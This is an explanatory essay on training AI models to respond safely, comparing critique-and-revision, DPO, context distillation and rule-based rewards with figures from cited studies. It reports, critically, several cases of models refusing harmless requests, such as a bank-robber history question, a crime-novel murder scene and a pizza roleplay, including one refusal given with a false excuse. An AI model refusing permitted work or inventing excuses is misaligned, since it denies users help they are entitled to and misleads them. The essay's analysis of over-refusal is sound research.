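During training on the cleaned text, the SFT loss fell from 2.06 to 1.73. During DPO, the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly rose from 32% to 68%, where guessing would give 50%. These results show that the model can train stably on cleaned data. Zhang had not yet run the planned tests of safety, helpfulness and repetition, so it is not known whether the model still repeats phrases such as wishing people a great day.

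Good training curves don't guarantee that a model will refuse harmful requests. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. In one experiment, the developers paired the model's own good refusals with its harmful replies and trained it on the pairs using direct preference optimization (DPO). The model learned to rank almost every training pair correctly, but it refused none of 16 new harmful requests. DPO had taught it to prefer one finished text to another, but when it wrote its own replies, it still began by complying and continued from that opening.

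### Faults that aren't there

A model asked to find something wrong will usually find something. Anthropic's grocery store example, published with all four rounds, shows this. In the first critique, the model correctly points out that the draft gives practical advice on stealing. In the second, it writes that its revised reply is "perfect", but the procedure has no way to stop there, so the model revises the reply anyway. In the third, it writes that the reply should condemn theft more strongly, and the revision adds "Please do not commit a crime." In the fourth, it writes that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, although there are no children in the conversation. The last revision tells the user that stealing is wrong and can hurt people.

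These later replies aren't dangerous, but each is slightly worse than the one before, and a developer who trains on all of them teaches the model to talk to adults as if they were children. An obvious improvement is to let the model answer that no change is needed, and to stop revising when it does.

Zhang gives a worse example. A user asks which bank robbers in history were most effective at getting away with it, and the model starts a list with John Dillinger. In its critique, the model writes that the answer contains nothing offensive but that the question might glorify criminals. The revision replaces the history with a lecture on the severity of crime.

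The DPO stage then made the problem worse. One of the two new replies to this question was another lecture, and the other refused, claiming that the answer would take "an immense amount of research". GPT-4o picked the refusal as less harmful. The resulting training example rewards refusing a harmless history question with a false excuse. The policy that Mu and colleagues used allows a summary of a historical event involving hate speech, so the original list would very likely have been acceptable under it.

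Stock phrases are another common fault. After too much reinforcement learning, Anthropic's model told people "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most provocative prompts. When one user asked whether white people are superior, the model firmly said no, then called the user "valued and worthy exactly as you are". Bai and colleagues attribute this to the reinforcement learning stage rather than to the revisions. Zhang's smileys, however, came from the revisions, and Ung and colleagues' chatbot learned its five near-identical apologies from replies that people had written. A developer can catch much of this with little effort by counting the most common sentences across the batch before training. Reading the replies one at a time won't reveal it, since each looks fine alone.

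### When revision means refusal

The most damaging mistake is to replace an answer to an allowed request with a refusal. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) give an example in *GR-SAP*, though they don't treat it as a mistake. Their method is meant to keep a model safe while a developer fine-tunes it for something else, such as mathematics. The model writes safety-related requests and answers them, a classifier flags the unsafe answers, and the developer mixes the results into the new training data.

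One of the invented requests is for a vivid description of a murder scene to help with a crime novel, and Llama 3 agrees to write it. Fang and colleagues present this as evidence that a safety-trained model can still produce harmful output. But murder scenes are a normal part of crime novels. Mu and colleagues' policy allows stories in which a character dies by suicide, and it's hard to see why a fictional murder should be worse. A developer might choose a stricter rule for a children's app, but it should then write that rule down.

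The revision prompt gives the model no chance to consider any of this. It contains the request, a statement that the request is harmful, and an instruction to refuse, but it doesn't include the draft or ask for a critique. If the classifier flags the murder scene, the model can only write a refusal, even if it would have been more sensible to cut one sentence or leave the scene alone.

By the study's own measure, replacing the flagged answers with refusals worked very well for Llama 3. The model later gave harmful replies to 4.99% of test requests when Fang and colleagues only dropped the flagged answers, and to 0.58% when they replaced them. The effect was much smaller for OLMo 2, which was safer to begin with and whose rate fell from 0.55% to 0.50%.

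These results show that examples the model got wrong are worth repairing, which matters to a developer with many flagged replies. They don't show that the repairs were good, because the researchers measured harmful replies and accuracy on tasks such as school mathematics, and a model that refused to help any novelist would do well on both. The risk of such needless refusals is greater because the researchers deliberately over-sampled the repaired examples, making them half of the safety examples where there were enough of them.

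*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* suggests what an over-refusal test might find. After failing with DPO, Menezes and colleagues used SFT on 1,539 refusals. When general examples made up only about a tenth of the data, the model refused half of the 34 harmless requests in a small test. Raising the share of general examples to nearly half helped a lot, but the model still refused some requests about helping a friend in crisis. They then halved the remaining errors by adding more examples of good answers to people in such situations. In a larger test, their final model refused 97% of harmful requests and 9% of harmless ones.

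### Pairs that differ in one place

Critique and revision produces a preference pair without extra work. The flagged reply is the rejected response, and the revision is the preferred one. If the revision changes only what was wrong, a model trained on the pair also learns fewer unintended lessons than it would from two replies written independently.

DPO compares $\log \rho(y_w)$ with $\log \rho(y_l)$, and each is a sum over the tokens of a response. If both responses open with the same 40 tokens, those tokens add the same amount to both sums and cancel out. Words that the responses share after their first difference cancel only approximately, because the model predicts them in different contexts.

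Suppose a chatbot answered the user in Łódź well but gave an American hotline. If the revision changes only the service and number, the draft and revision form a training pair that differs only in that error. The developer would need similar pairs for other countries, or the model might learn to give everyone a Polish hotline. The productivity tip is a poor candidate for revision because nothing in it is worth keeping.

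D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, tested minimal revisions for general quality rather than safety. Llama 3-8B answered 32,000 prompts, and GPT-4-turbo, a stronger model, revised each answer to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging while keeping most of the text. In one example, it corrected a count of Paris restaurants from two to three but also added a remark about the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital", so even a minimal revision can add unnecessary material.

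The researchers compared these pairs with three other kinds, using both DPO and a new loss of their own called APO-zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w)\big) + \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)$$

DPO uses only the gap in likelihood between the two responses. APO-zero has a separate term for each, so it always raises the likelihood of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The table gives the best gain, in percentage points, on a benchmark of difficult questions, and leaves out pairs in which other models wrote both answers.

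| How GPT-4-turbo supplied the preferred response | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|
| Revised the model's answer | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| Chose the better of two answers by the model | +4.00 | +4.65 |
| Wrote a new answer | −5.00 | −1.70 |

Revised answers did far better than new ones by the same strong model, which supports the argument for small differences. But with ordinary DPO, revision did worse than choosing between two of the model's own answers. The gain of 7.65 points also came from the best of 18 checkpoints, whose average gain was 2.93. On a second version of the benchmark, the two methods scored about the same under DPO, with 5.05 points for revision and 5.20 for choosing. A developer who wants to use minimal revisions should therefore test the loss function as well as the data.

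When D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used SFT on the preferred responses alone, the order changed again, with new answers gaining 2.45 points and revised ones 0.65. This makes sense because SFT doesn't use the rejected response, so it can't benefit from that response's similarity to the preferred one. These results give a developer who plans to use only SFT little reason to preserve the wording of a flagged reply.

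Later work on preference data has mostly looked at how much better the preferred response should be than the rejected one, rather than how similar their wording should be. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that the quality of the preferred response matters most, and that making the rejected one worse soon stops helping. *AIR* (2025) found that moderate gaps in quality worked better than small or large ones. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes a set of pairs that failed, possibly because strong models had written both responses and they differed little in quality. These findings are compatible with minimal revision, because two replies can share nearly all their words and still differ greatly in quality, for example if one gives the wrong phone number.

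For safety repairs, *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) paired a safer model's replies with the original model's. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone kept the text fluent but made it only slightly safer, while direct preference optimization (DPO) alone made it safer but less fluent. Using both produced safe, readable replies, which supports running SFT on the replacement responses before DPO.

The preferred response can also be one the model writes without revising a draft. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares human-written refusals with refusals the model was prompted to write, and adopts the model's. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes sampling several replies and choosing one that is safe, helpful and natural for the model, to avoid teaching it a narrow habit of refusing. This method discards the prompt if none of the samples is safe. A revision would be most useful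 for those prompts, because the model handles them worst.

### Claude's part in its own training

Anthropic still uses critique and revision, but in January 2026 it published a very different constitution, which describes in detail what Claude is, how it should behave and what it should value. Fortune (2026) describes the document as central to a training method in which Claude criticises and revises its own responses. A spokesperson said that models need to understand why Anthropic wants certain behaviour to use good judgement in new situations.

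Anthropic now also says that Claude uses the constitution to write many kinds of training data, including material that helps it learn the document, conversations in which the document might matter, and responses that follow it. Claude's role has therefore grown from revising replies to also writing some of the conversations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a later Anthropic study, examines how a final rewriting step affects the trained model.

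## Responses generated with safety instructions that are later removed

Critique and revision starts from a bad reply, which a developer can often avoid by giving the model safety instructions before it writes. But those instructions take up space in every conversation, and the model has to process them each time. Context distillation trains the model to reply without the instructions as it would with them. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) proposes a faster way to do context distillation and calls safety prompts prime candidates for it.

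The method needs two models, which are often two copies of the same one. The teacher sees the instructions $c$ and the conversation $x$, and gives a reply $y$ the probability $p(y \mid c, x)$. The student sees only the conversation, and gives the reply the probability $p_\theta(y \mid x)$. Training adjusts the student's parameters $\theta$ to bring the two closer together. The usual measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

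$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

$P$ and $Q$ are two sets of probabilities for the same options $v$. The divergence is zero when they agree, and grows when $Q$ gives little probability to an option that is likely under $P$.

### Sampling a reply or matching probabilities

In the simpler form, the teacher writes a reply with the safety instructions in its prompt. The developer then deletes the instructions and trains the student on the conversation and the reply, using ordinary SFT. The reply is a replacement response that a reviewer can read.

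In the other form, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, including those the teacher didn't pick. Suppose only three tokens could begin the reply to the user in Łódź. "That" leads to "That sounds exhausting", "Are" leads to a question about suicide, and "Try" leads to the productivity tip.

| First token | Teacher | Student | Push when matching probabilities | Push after sampling "That" |
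|---|---|---|---|---|
| That | 0.6 | 0.2 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| Are | 0.3 | 0.1 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Try | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.6 | −0.7 |

The divergence of the student from the teacher is

$$0.6 \log \tfrac{0.6}{0.2} + 0.3 \log \tfrac{0.3}{0.1} + 0.1 \log \tfrac{0.1}{0.7} \approx 0.79$$

The last two columns show how training changes the raw score behind each token's probability. The push is the token's target probability minus the student's current one. When the student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities, those probabilities are the targets, so the scores for "That" and "Are" both go up. When the developer samples one reply and it begins with "That", the target is 1 for "That" and 0 for the other tokens. Training then pushes the score for "Are" down, although the teacher assigns it three times the probability the student does.

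Over many samples these errors average out, and the two forms push training in the same direction. But a flagged conversation may get only one replacement response, and one time in ten this teacher would begin it with "Try" and write another productivity tip. Developers therefore filter the samples before training on them.

*ThinkSafe* (2026) is a recent version of the sampled form. It adds an instruction to refuse when the request is harmful, uses a guard model (a classifier that looks for unsafe text) to discard unsafe replies, and fine-tunes the original model on the rest. The paper lists several limits. The instruction works only if the model already has some knowledge of safety, and the training data is only as good as the guard model's judgement. The tests also used single messages, so they don't show how well the method would repair a reply that comes after a dozen messages.

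### A 4,600-word prompt

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) introduced context distillation at Anthropic. The researchers' models could continue a text but had not been trained as chatbots. To make them act like chatbots, the researchers placed before each user's message 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers had written this 4,600-word prompt without much planning.

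Askell and colleagues wanted the models to behave as if they had just read the 14 conversations, without predicting that those conversations would appear again. Fine-tuning on the prompt itself would have taught the models to predict the conversations. For example, a model that has just read the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts 64 next, but fine-tuning it on that sequence would teach it that such texts begin at 1, and give it no reason to predict 64 at the start of a new text.

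They put the prompt in front of existing text, so no one had to write or sample replies. Half of the text was ordinary pretraining data, and half came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They ran their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, on this text. At each position, they stored its probabilities for the 50 most likely next tokens and grouped all other tokens into a 51st category. They then trained models of several sizes to match these probabilities without the prompt.

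Distillation reduced toxic text about as much as the prompt did. People who chatted with both versions preferred the prompted one about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues treat as weak evidence that distillation had lost something. The prompt also improved the larger models' scores on a test of harmlessness, although none of its 14 conversations shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request. This improvement is encouraging because no set of instructions can cover everything. But modern chatbots have already had the training that this prompt substituted for, so the benefit is likely to be smaller today.

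### Meta's safety preprompts

Meta used the sampled form to make *Llama 2* safer. It put a short "preprompt", such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant", before each prompt that annotators had written to provoke unsafe replies. It then sampled a reply, removed the preprompt and trained the model on the original prompt and the reply. Meta used templates to vary the preprompt with other positive adjectives, such as "respectful" or "wise".

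Annotators had also labelled the prompts by type of risk, which let Meta write longer preprompts with step-by-step instructions for answering each type. For criminal requests, for example, the model was to deal with any immediate danger, refuse, suggest legal alternatives and invite further questions.

The longer preprompts raised scores from Meta's safety reward model more than the general ones did, but one published example makes those scores look less convincing. A user asks for a silly guide to persuading people that the moon landing was faked, and the longer preprompt tells the model to refute any misinformation immediately. The reply recommends fact-checking and credible sources but never mentions the moon. The reply written under a general preprompt says that the landing was not faked. Meta still presents the longer preprompt's reply as the more relevant one.

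Preprompts could make answers to harmless prompts worse and cause more refusals, so Meta used them only on provocative prompts. Even then, they sometimes made a good answer worse. One user asked whether the Republican Party's symbol is an elephant because its members are fat and lazy. Without a preprompt, the model said no and described the 19th-century Thomas Nast cartoon that the symbol comes from. With a preprompt, it warned against stereotypes and didn't explain where the symbol comes from.

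Meta scored each reply generated with safety instructions against the model's original answer, and kept the new reply only if the safety reward model preferred it. This helped most with prompts that the model had handled badly, and limited the damage to answers that were already good.

But a useless reply can get a higher safety score than a helpful one. In another of Meta's experiments, a user asks the model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza and invites her out for a slice. A version trained without safety data plays along, and its reply scores 0.58 for safety and 0.84 for helpfulness. The version trained with the most safety data declines on the grounds that strong opinions about pizza are inappropriate in a professional setting, and its reply scores 0.70 for safety and 0.04 for helpfulness. If these had been the two candidates in context distillation, Meta would have kept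 the refusal under its rule. A developer could prevent this by also requiring that the helpfulness score not fall.

*Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) points out that, in addition to distillation, Meta used a safety prompt in its published evaluations and later released that prompt as the default. Meta then recommended dropping the default prompt because the model was refusing too many acceptable requests.

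### Training on the student's own replies

A student that trains on the teacher's replies learns how to continue a good opening. In use, it has to continue its own openings, including the bad ones. On-policy context distillation trains it on those instead. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, describe the procedure:

1. The student writes a reply without the instructions.
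2. The teacher reads the instructions, the conversation and the student's reply, and gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at each of those positions.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

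where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the reply. The student's probabilities now come first in the divergence, so they also set the weights. In the three-token example this changes the figure from 0.79 to 1.03. Only "Try" adds to it, because that is the only token the student favours more than the teacher does. Training therefore concentrates on the mistakes that the student is likely to make.

The method never produces a replacement response, which is awkward for a developer with flagged replies. The student writes a reply that may be bad, and the teacher scores it without writing a better one. A reviewer can check the instructions before training and the trained model afterwards, but has no improved reply to read in between.

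Ye and colleagues tested the method with a safety system prompt, which is a set of safety instructions that a developer puts before every conversation. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 500 test items.

| Model | Untrained, no instructions | Untrained, with instructions | Ordinary context distillation | On-policy context distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
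| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

Both kinds of distillation did better than leaving the instructions in the prompt. The on-policy version did slightly better than the other on two models and equally well on the third. With 500 items, a gap of one or two points could easily be chance. The researchers also averaged the three checkpoints that did best on the test.

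There is also some evidence that on-policy training does less damage to other skills. When Ye and colleagues distilled the safety prompt from a 7-billion-parameter model into one with 3 billion, the on-policy student scored about four points higher than the ordinary one on medical questions, which it had not been trained on.

The "safety" task, however, was to decide whether text was offensive or hateful and explain why. The system prompt included instructions to be factually accurate, pay attention to tone and give a balanced view, but no rules about what to tell users. A model could get much better at this task without giving the user in Łódź a better reply.

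Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, tested a similar method on actual replies. The teacher was a frozen copy of the student. For harmful requests, it got an instruction that steered it towards refusing, and for harmless ones, it got an instruction that encouraged it to help. The researchers compared this method with their own reproduction of *ThinkSafe* on five models.

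On the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, training on sampled text cut harmful replies from 66% to 19%, and on-policy training cut them to 15%. Over-refusals rose from 2% to 15% with sampled text, but only to 6% with on-policy training. On the next model up, Qwen3-1.7B, on-policy training left fewer harmful replies than sampled text (4% against 14%) but more over-refusals (12% against 5%). Averaged over all five models, on-policy training led to 4.7 percentage points fewer harmful replies and 2.9 points fewer over-refusals.

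Fu and colleagues also looked at where in a reply the instructions made a difference. In harmful replies from the smallest model, the teacher and the untrained student disagreed most over the first 10 tokens, and much less after about 30. This drop makes sense, because once the student has written "Try splitting the day into", even a teacher with excellent instructions will predict something like "25-minute blocks". On-policy training concentrates on the tokens where the two disagree, whereas SFT gives the opening words no special weight.

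The sampled form still has advantages. *ThinkSafe* reports coming close to on-policy self-distillation in both safety and reasoning on Qwen3-0.6B, with much less training time. The sampled form also produces text that a person can read. For a developer who wants to repair a few thousand flagged replies and check the repairs, I think this matters more than a few points on a benchmark.

### Putting the instructions back

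A developer that has distilled its safety rules into a model may still keep them in the system prompt as a precaution. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Context Returns* that this repetition often makes the model worse.

They ran on-policy context distillation in 14 combinations of model and task, then tested each trained model with and without the original instructions. In eight of the 14, restoring the instructions lowered accuracy and turned many correct answers into wrong ones. The researchers call the second effect "harm" and measure it as the share of a model's correct answers without the instructions that become wrong with them. The table shows their results, in per cent, on nearly the same safety test that Ye and colleagues used.

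| Model | Correct without instructions | Correct with instructions restored | Harm | Harm after the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.3 | 74.2 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.8 | 77.5 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.3 | 72.2 | 7.4 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 78.2 | 5.5 | 3.3 |

With the instructions, between 5 and 8% of the correct answers became wrong. Some wrong answers also became correct, so overall accuracy hardly changed for three of the models and rose for the fourth. Almost any change to a prompt will change some answers, so an unrelated instruction would probably have caused some of the new errors too.

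The damage was greater on other tasks. On medical questions, Llama 3.2 3B's score fell from 74.8% to 65.3% when its instructions were restored. In a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes, one model's win rate fell from 63.8% to 52.6%, and it lost 41% of the games it had won without the instructions. It would have lost some of those games in a replay even without the instructions, because its moves are partly random.

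The same study casts doubt on the biggest gain that Ye and colleagues reported. It found that Llama 3.2 3B scored 60.8% without instructions before any training, whereas Ye and colleagues found 30.7%. Much of the model's apparent improvement may therefore come from how they set up their test.

The harm likely occurs because the training loss compares the student without the instructions to the teacher with them. The loss doesn't measure how the student responds when it also has the instructions, and updating the student's parameters can change that response.

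Wang, Chen and colleagues propose a remedy called No-Context Anchoring, which adds a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{sg}[p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)] \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid c, x)\big)$$

The "sg" stands for stop-gradient, which means this term treats the student's probabilities without the instructions as a fixed target. The student then learns to give the same reply when the instructions are present. The term adds one more pass through the model at each training step.

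The remedy reduced harm in 12 of the 14 configurations, and by 7.2 percentage points on average across all 14. Harm rose slightly on a mathematics task, from 7.1% to 7.5%, and rose more, from 5.6% to 13.3%, in a version of the grid game in which the trained model still benefited from the instructions. In that version, the win rate with instructions also fell from 86.5% to 70.1%. The researchers trained each configuration only once, so some of the smaller differences may not replicate.

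These tasks all have right and wrong answers, so the study doesn't show how a chatbot already trained to follow its safety rules would respond to someone in distress if those rules were also in its prompt. It might become too cautious, as Llama 2 did with its default prompt, although that prompt might have had the same effect on a model without distillation. A developer should test the trained model with the exact system prompt it will be deployed with, because testing it only without one could miss the problem.

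Anchoring may also have a drawback that these tests would not reveal. A model that has learned to reply the same way with or without its instructions may be slow to change its replies when the developer edits those instructions. For example, if the developer adds a line about finding a crisis service in the user's own language, the reply should change. It may be better to distil the rules that rarely change and leave phone numbers and recent amendments in the system prompt.

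### What a short instruction cannot convey

Suppose the developer puts "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of the conversation from Łódź and samples a reply. An invented but typical result might be:

> I'm so sorry you're feeling this way. Looking for work can be very discouraging, and it's important to take care of your mental health. Please consider reaching out to a friend, a family member or a mental health professional. If you're in crisis, you can call or text 988. Remember, you are not alone, and better days are ahead.

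This reply contains nothing dangerous, so a guard model would probably pass it, and a safety reward model would probably score it above the productivity tip. It would then go into the training data. But it includes no question about what the user meant, and it gives an American phone number to someone in Poland.

A strong current model might well do better, asking about suicide and finding a Polish service without being told. A short instruction can bring out what a model has already learned, but it doesn't convey this developer's decisions, such as to ask about suicide plainly, leave out self-improvement advice and use an international directory when no local service is known. The model has to infer these decisions, and may do so differently in the next conversation.

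The instruction's wording also matters. Fu and colleagues measured how often each instruction turned an unsafe reply to a harmful request into a safe one. The rate ranged from 9% to 78% of requests among the instructions they used for training. In each of the three models they tried, instructions with higher rates before training led to fewer harmful replies afterwards. A developer can measure this rate before training, using little compute.

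Fu and colleagues' method would be less useful for the user in Łódź, because it needs a label for each request, harmful or harmless, to choose the teacher's instruction. If the developer labels this conversation harmful, the instruction steers the teacher towards refusing someone who hasn't asked for anything, and if the label is harmless, it encourages the teacher to help, perhaps with the job search. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) makes the related point that *ThinkSafe* and similar methods deal with broad categories of harm, which is a different problem from learning where to draw the line within a single topic.

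More detailed safety instructions can increase over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests. In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested prompts of different lengths on Qwen3 models without further training. With the 8-billion-parameter model, a one-sentence reminder not to answer prohibited questions raised safe replies from 69% to 84% and over-refusals from 5% to 13%. A stronger prompt that listed 21 areas of risk made the models safer still, but they also refused more harmless requests, often because they wrongly matched a request to a prohibited category.

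The researchers argue that distilling such rules teaches a model to associate remembering a rule with refusing. They trained their own model to look up rules only when it needs them, and its 8-billion-parameter version reached 99% safe replies with 4% over-refusals. The result is impressive but somewhat inflated, because the same family of guard models supplied the training rewards and graded the tests.

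A list of 21 headings names the dangerous topics but doesn't explain what a good answer looks like. For the user in Łódź, the instructions would have to include the three-line policy itself. OpenAI's deliberative alignment goes further by putting detailed written rules in the teacher's prompt.

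## Responses generated from a detailed written policy

In policy-conditioned generation, the developer puts detailed rules in a model's prompt, and another model checks the replies against them. People still write the policy and label some examples to test the checks, but they don't write the replies.

### From a policy to a checked response

A full version of the process has five steps:

1. A classifier reads the conversation and assigns it to a category in the policy.
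2. Software looks up the response type for that category, such as "comply" or "decline with care".
3. A model writes a response with the conversation and that part of the policy in its prompt.
4. A grader, which is a model that scores or classifies responses, checks the response against each rule.
5. If any check fails, the model writes another response. If they all pass, the developer removes the policy from the prompt and trains on the conversation and the response.

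The grader checks one rule at a time because models answer narrow questions more accurately. Mu and colleagues found that a model was better at judging whether a text contains an apology than at rating a whole reply against a long policy. They therefore split their policy into 21 yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains judgmental language", and wrote rules for which combinations made a reply good or bad.

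### Two drafts for the user in Łódź

If the classifier recognises that the invented three-line policy applies, the response type is "decline with care". The model might then write:

> You've been looking for a long time, and it sounds like it has worn you down. Are you having thoughts of suicide? If you are, you can call or text 988 at any hour. It might also help to set a smaller target for next week.

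The developer could turn the policy into five checks. A second draft might open with the same two sentences and continue:

> If you are, I'd like you to have someone to talk to today. In Poland you can call (crisis service, number), and if you might act on those thoughts, call 112. What has today been like?

| Check | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the feeling | Pass | Pass |
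| Asks plainly about suicide | Pass | Pass |
| Gives no methods | Pass | Pass |
| Gives no self-improvement advice | Fail | Pass |
| Names a service that works in the user's country | Fail | Pass |

The last check is the hardest to automate. The grader needs the whole conversation, because the user mentioned Poland long before the final message. The check also requires a current list of crisis services. It makes sense to have the grader identify the country and ordinary software compare the number with the list. The software can also insert the international directory when the list has no local service.

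The second draft passes every check, but the human writer's reply was arguably better. The writer asked whether the user meant the applications or suicide, which makes the question less startling for someone who only meant the applications. No rule requires naming both possibilities, so the process doesn't select for replies that do.

### Rules compared with human data

Mu and colleagues ran the closest direct test of this approach against human data. Their method, Rule Based Rewards, uses written rules both to produce training responses and to reward the model in later reinforcement learning.

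For each of about 6,700 conversations, the researchers wanted a set of four replies. When the chatbot should refuse, for example, the set had one ideal refusal, two refusals with faults such as a judgmental tone, and one reply with the forbidden content. A model trained only to be helpful wrote all four from descriptions in the policy. Graders and other filters checked that each reply had the intended traits, and the model tried again when a reply failed. The ideal replies became examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

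The researchers labelled 518 replies by hand, marking whether each statement was true of each reply. Of the replies, 268 were to requests the model should fulfil, 132 to requests it should refuse briefly and 118 to requests it should refuse gently. The researchers used the labels to improve the graders' prompts.

The comparison model was trained on ratings and ideal replies from annotators who had worked with similar policies for several months. The annotators could copy an ideal reply instead of writing one, or prompt a model for a perfect refusal, so some of the "human" responses may have been model text they had picked.

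Both models then went through reinforcement learning. The human ratings helped to train a reward model, while the rules added their own score to that of a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

Each $\phi_i$ is a number from the grader, such as the probability that the reply contains an apology, and $w_i$ is its weight. The researchers chose the weights by penalising any case where a better reply did not score at least one point higher than a worse one.

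Members of the research team judged the final models' replies without knowing which model had written them. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Training data | Replies without unsafe content | Allowed requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety data | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness and rules | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

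The model trained with human data was perfectly safe in this test, but it refused about 15% of the requests it should have answered, including one for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball. The model trained with the rules was slightly less safe but refused far less often.

The rule-trained model scores highest on F1, a kind of average that drops sharply if either score is low. The model with no safety training also scores higher than the one trained on human safety data, because F1 gives unsafe replies and needless refusals equal weight. A developer repairing replies about suicide might well consider unsafe replies worse. On unsafe requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, an automated check found unsafe content in about 4% of replies from the rule-trained model, 0.2% from the human-trained model and 31% from the model without safety data.

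### The model that refused everything

The human-data result in the table comes from a second attempt. After the first attempt, the model refused every allowed request in the test, which also gave it a "perfect" safety score.

Mu and colleagues traced the fault to an imbalance in the ratings. Annotators gave good refusals of unsafe requests the top score. Refusals of allowed requests should have received low scores, but only a third of the conversations with allowed requests included a refusal. The ratings therefore covered three times as many good refusals as bad ones. Although this safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, it led the model to score refusals of harmless requests almost as highly as helpful answers.

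The researchers repaired the data by hand. For each allowed request, they replaced one of the weaker replies with a refusal from a list of about 50. The annotators had followed their instructions, which asked for varied replies but didn't specify how many allowed requests needed a refusal. Vague instructions also led to the US hotline mistake.

An imbalanced mix of training prompts can cause over-refusal even when the reward is based on rules. As the researchers raised the share of prompts that called for a brief refusal, the model became safer but also refused more harmless requests. Raising the share that called for a gentle refusal improved the style of those replies without harming the other safety measures.

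A set of replacement responses is especially likely to be unbalanced, because most flagged conversations that need a repair involve a sensitive topic. False alarms can help balance it. If a detector flags a harmless question about crime fiction that the chatbot answered well, the developer can train on the original answer. Such examples show the boundary between harmless and harmful requests, and they take almost no work to write.

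### What the written responses contributed

A developer can't use the human evaluation to decide who should write replacement responses, because the gap could have come from either the SFT examples or the reward. Annotators supplied both SFT examples and ratings for a reward model, while the rules were used to produce SFT examples and as a reward.

The study's smaller experiments, which used automated scoring and a model trained with about 0.5% of the largest model's compute, separate the two somewhat. The appendix appears to swap the headings for safety and non-refusal, so the table follows the description in the main text. The figures are percentages, and "ideal refusals" are brief refusals without stylistic faults.

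| SFT examples | Reward in later training | Safe | Allowed requests not refused | F1 | Ideal refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | None yet | 90.9 | 88.7 | 89.8 | 53.9 |
| Rules | None yet | 89.7 | 90.0 | 89.9 | 56.2 |
| Human | Human ratings | 99.3 | 75.3 | 85.7 | 93.8 |
| Human | Human ratings and rules | 96.2 | 91.7 | 93.9 | 83.5 |
| Rules | Helpfulness and rules | 94.5 | 93.7 | 94.1 | 76.7 |
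| Rules | Helpfulness only | 89.2 | 95.6 | 92.3 | 0.0 |
| No safety examples | Helpfulness and rules | 95.8 | 88.8 | 92.2 | 61.7 |
| No safety examples | Helpfulness only | 84.9 | 95.6 | 89.9 | 0.0 |

After SFT alone, the two sets of responses produced almost identical models. The models diverged during reinforcement learning. When the researchers added the rules to the human reward model, most of the difference disappeared, even though that model had started from human examples. In this study, the reward seems to have mattered much more than who wrote the responses.

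This result helps developers who can't afford thousands of human-written replies. But the tests mostly measured unsafe content, refusals and the style of brief refusals, so they would not have detected a clinician's better way of asking about suicide.

The ablation with only the rule-generated SFT examples, in the sixth row, is closest to the case of a developer who trains on replacement responses and changes nothing else. These examples raised the final model's safety score from 84.9% to 89.2% without causing more refusals, but their style didn't last. More than half of the brief refusals were ideal after SFT, but none were after the model had trained on a reward for helpfulness alone. A developer who runs reinforcement learning after training on replacement responses should check that the reward still favours that kind of reply.

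### Training on the reasoning as well

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that also teaches the model the policy's content. It relies on a chain of thought, the intermediate steps a reasoning model writes before its answer. OpenAI used the method for its o-series models, starting with o1.

OpenAI first trained a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. For each safety prompt $x$ in category $k$, it put the relevant policy text $s_k$ in the system prompt and sampled both a chain of thought $z$ and an answer $y$:

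$$(z, y) \sim G_{\text{base}}(\,\cdot \mid s_k, x)$$

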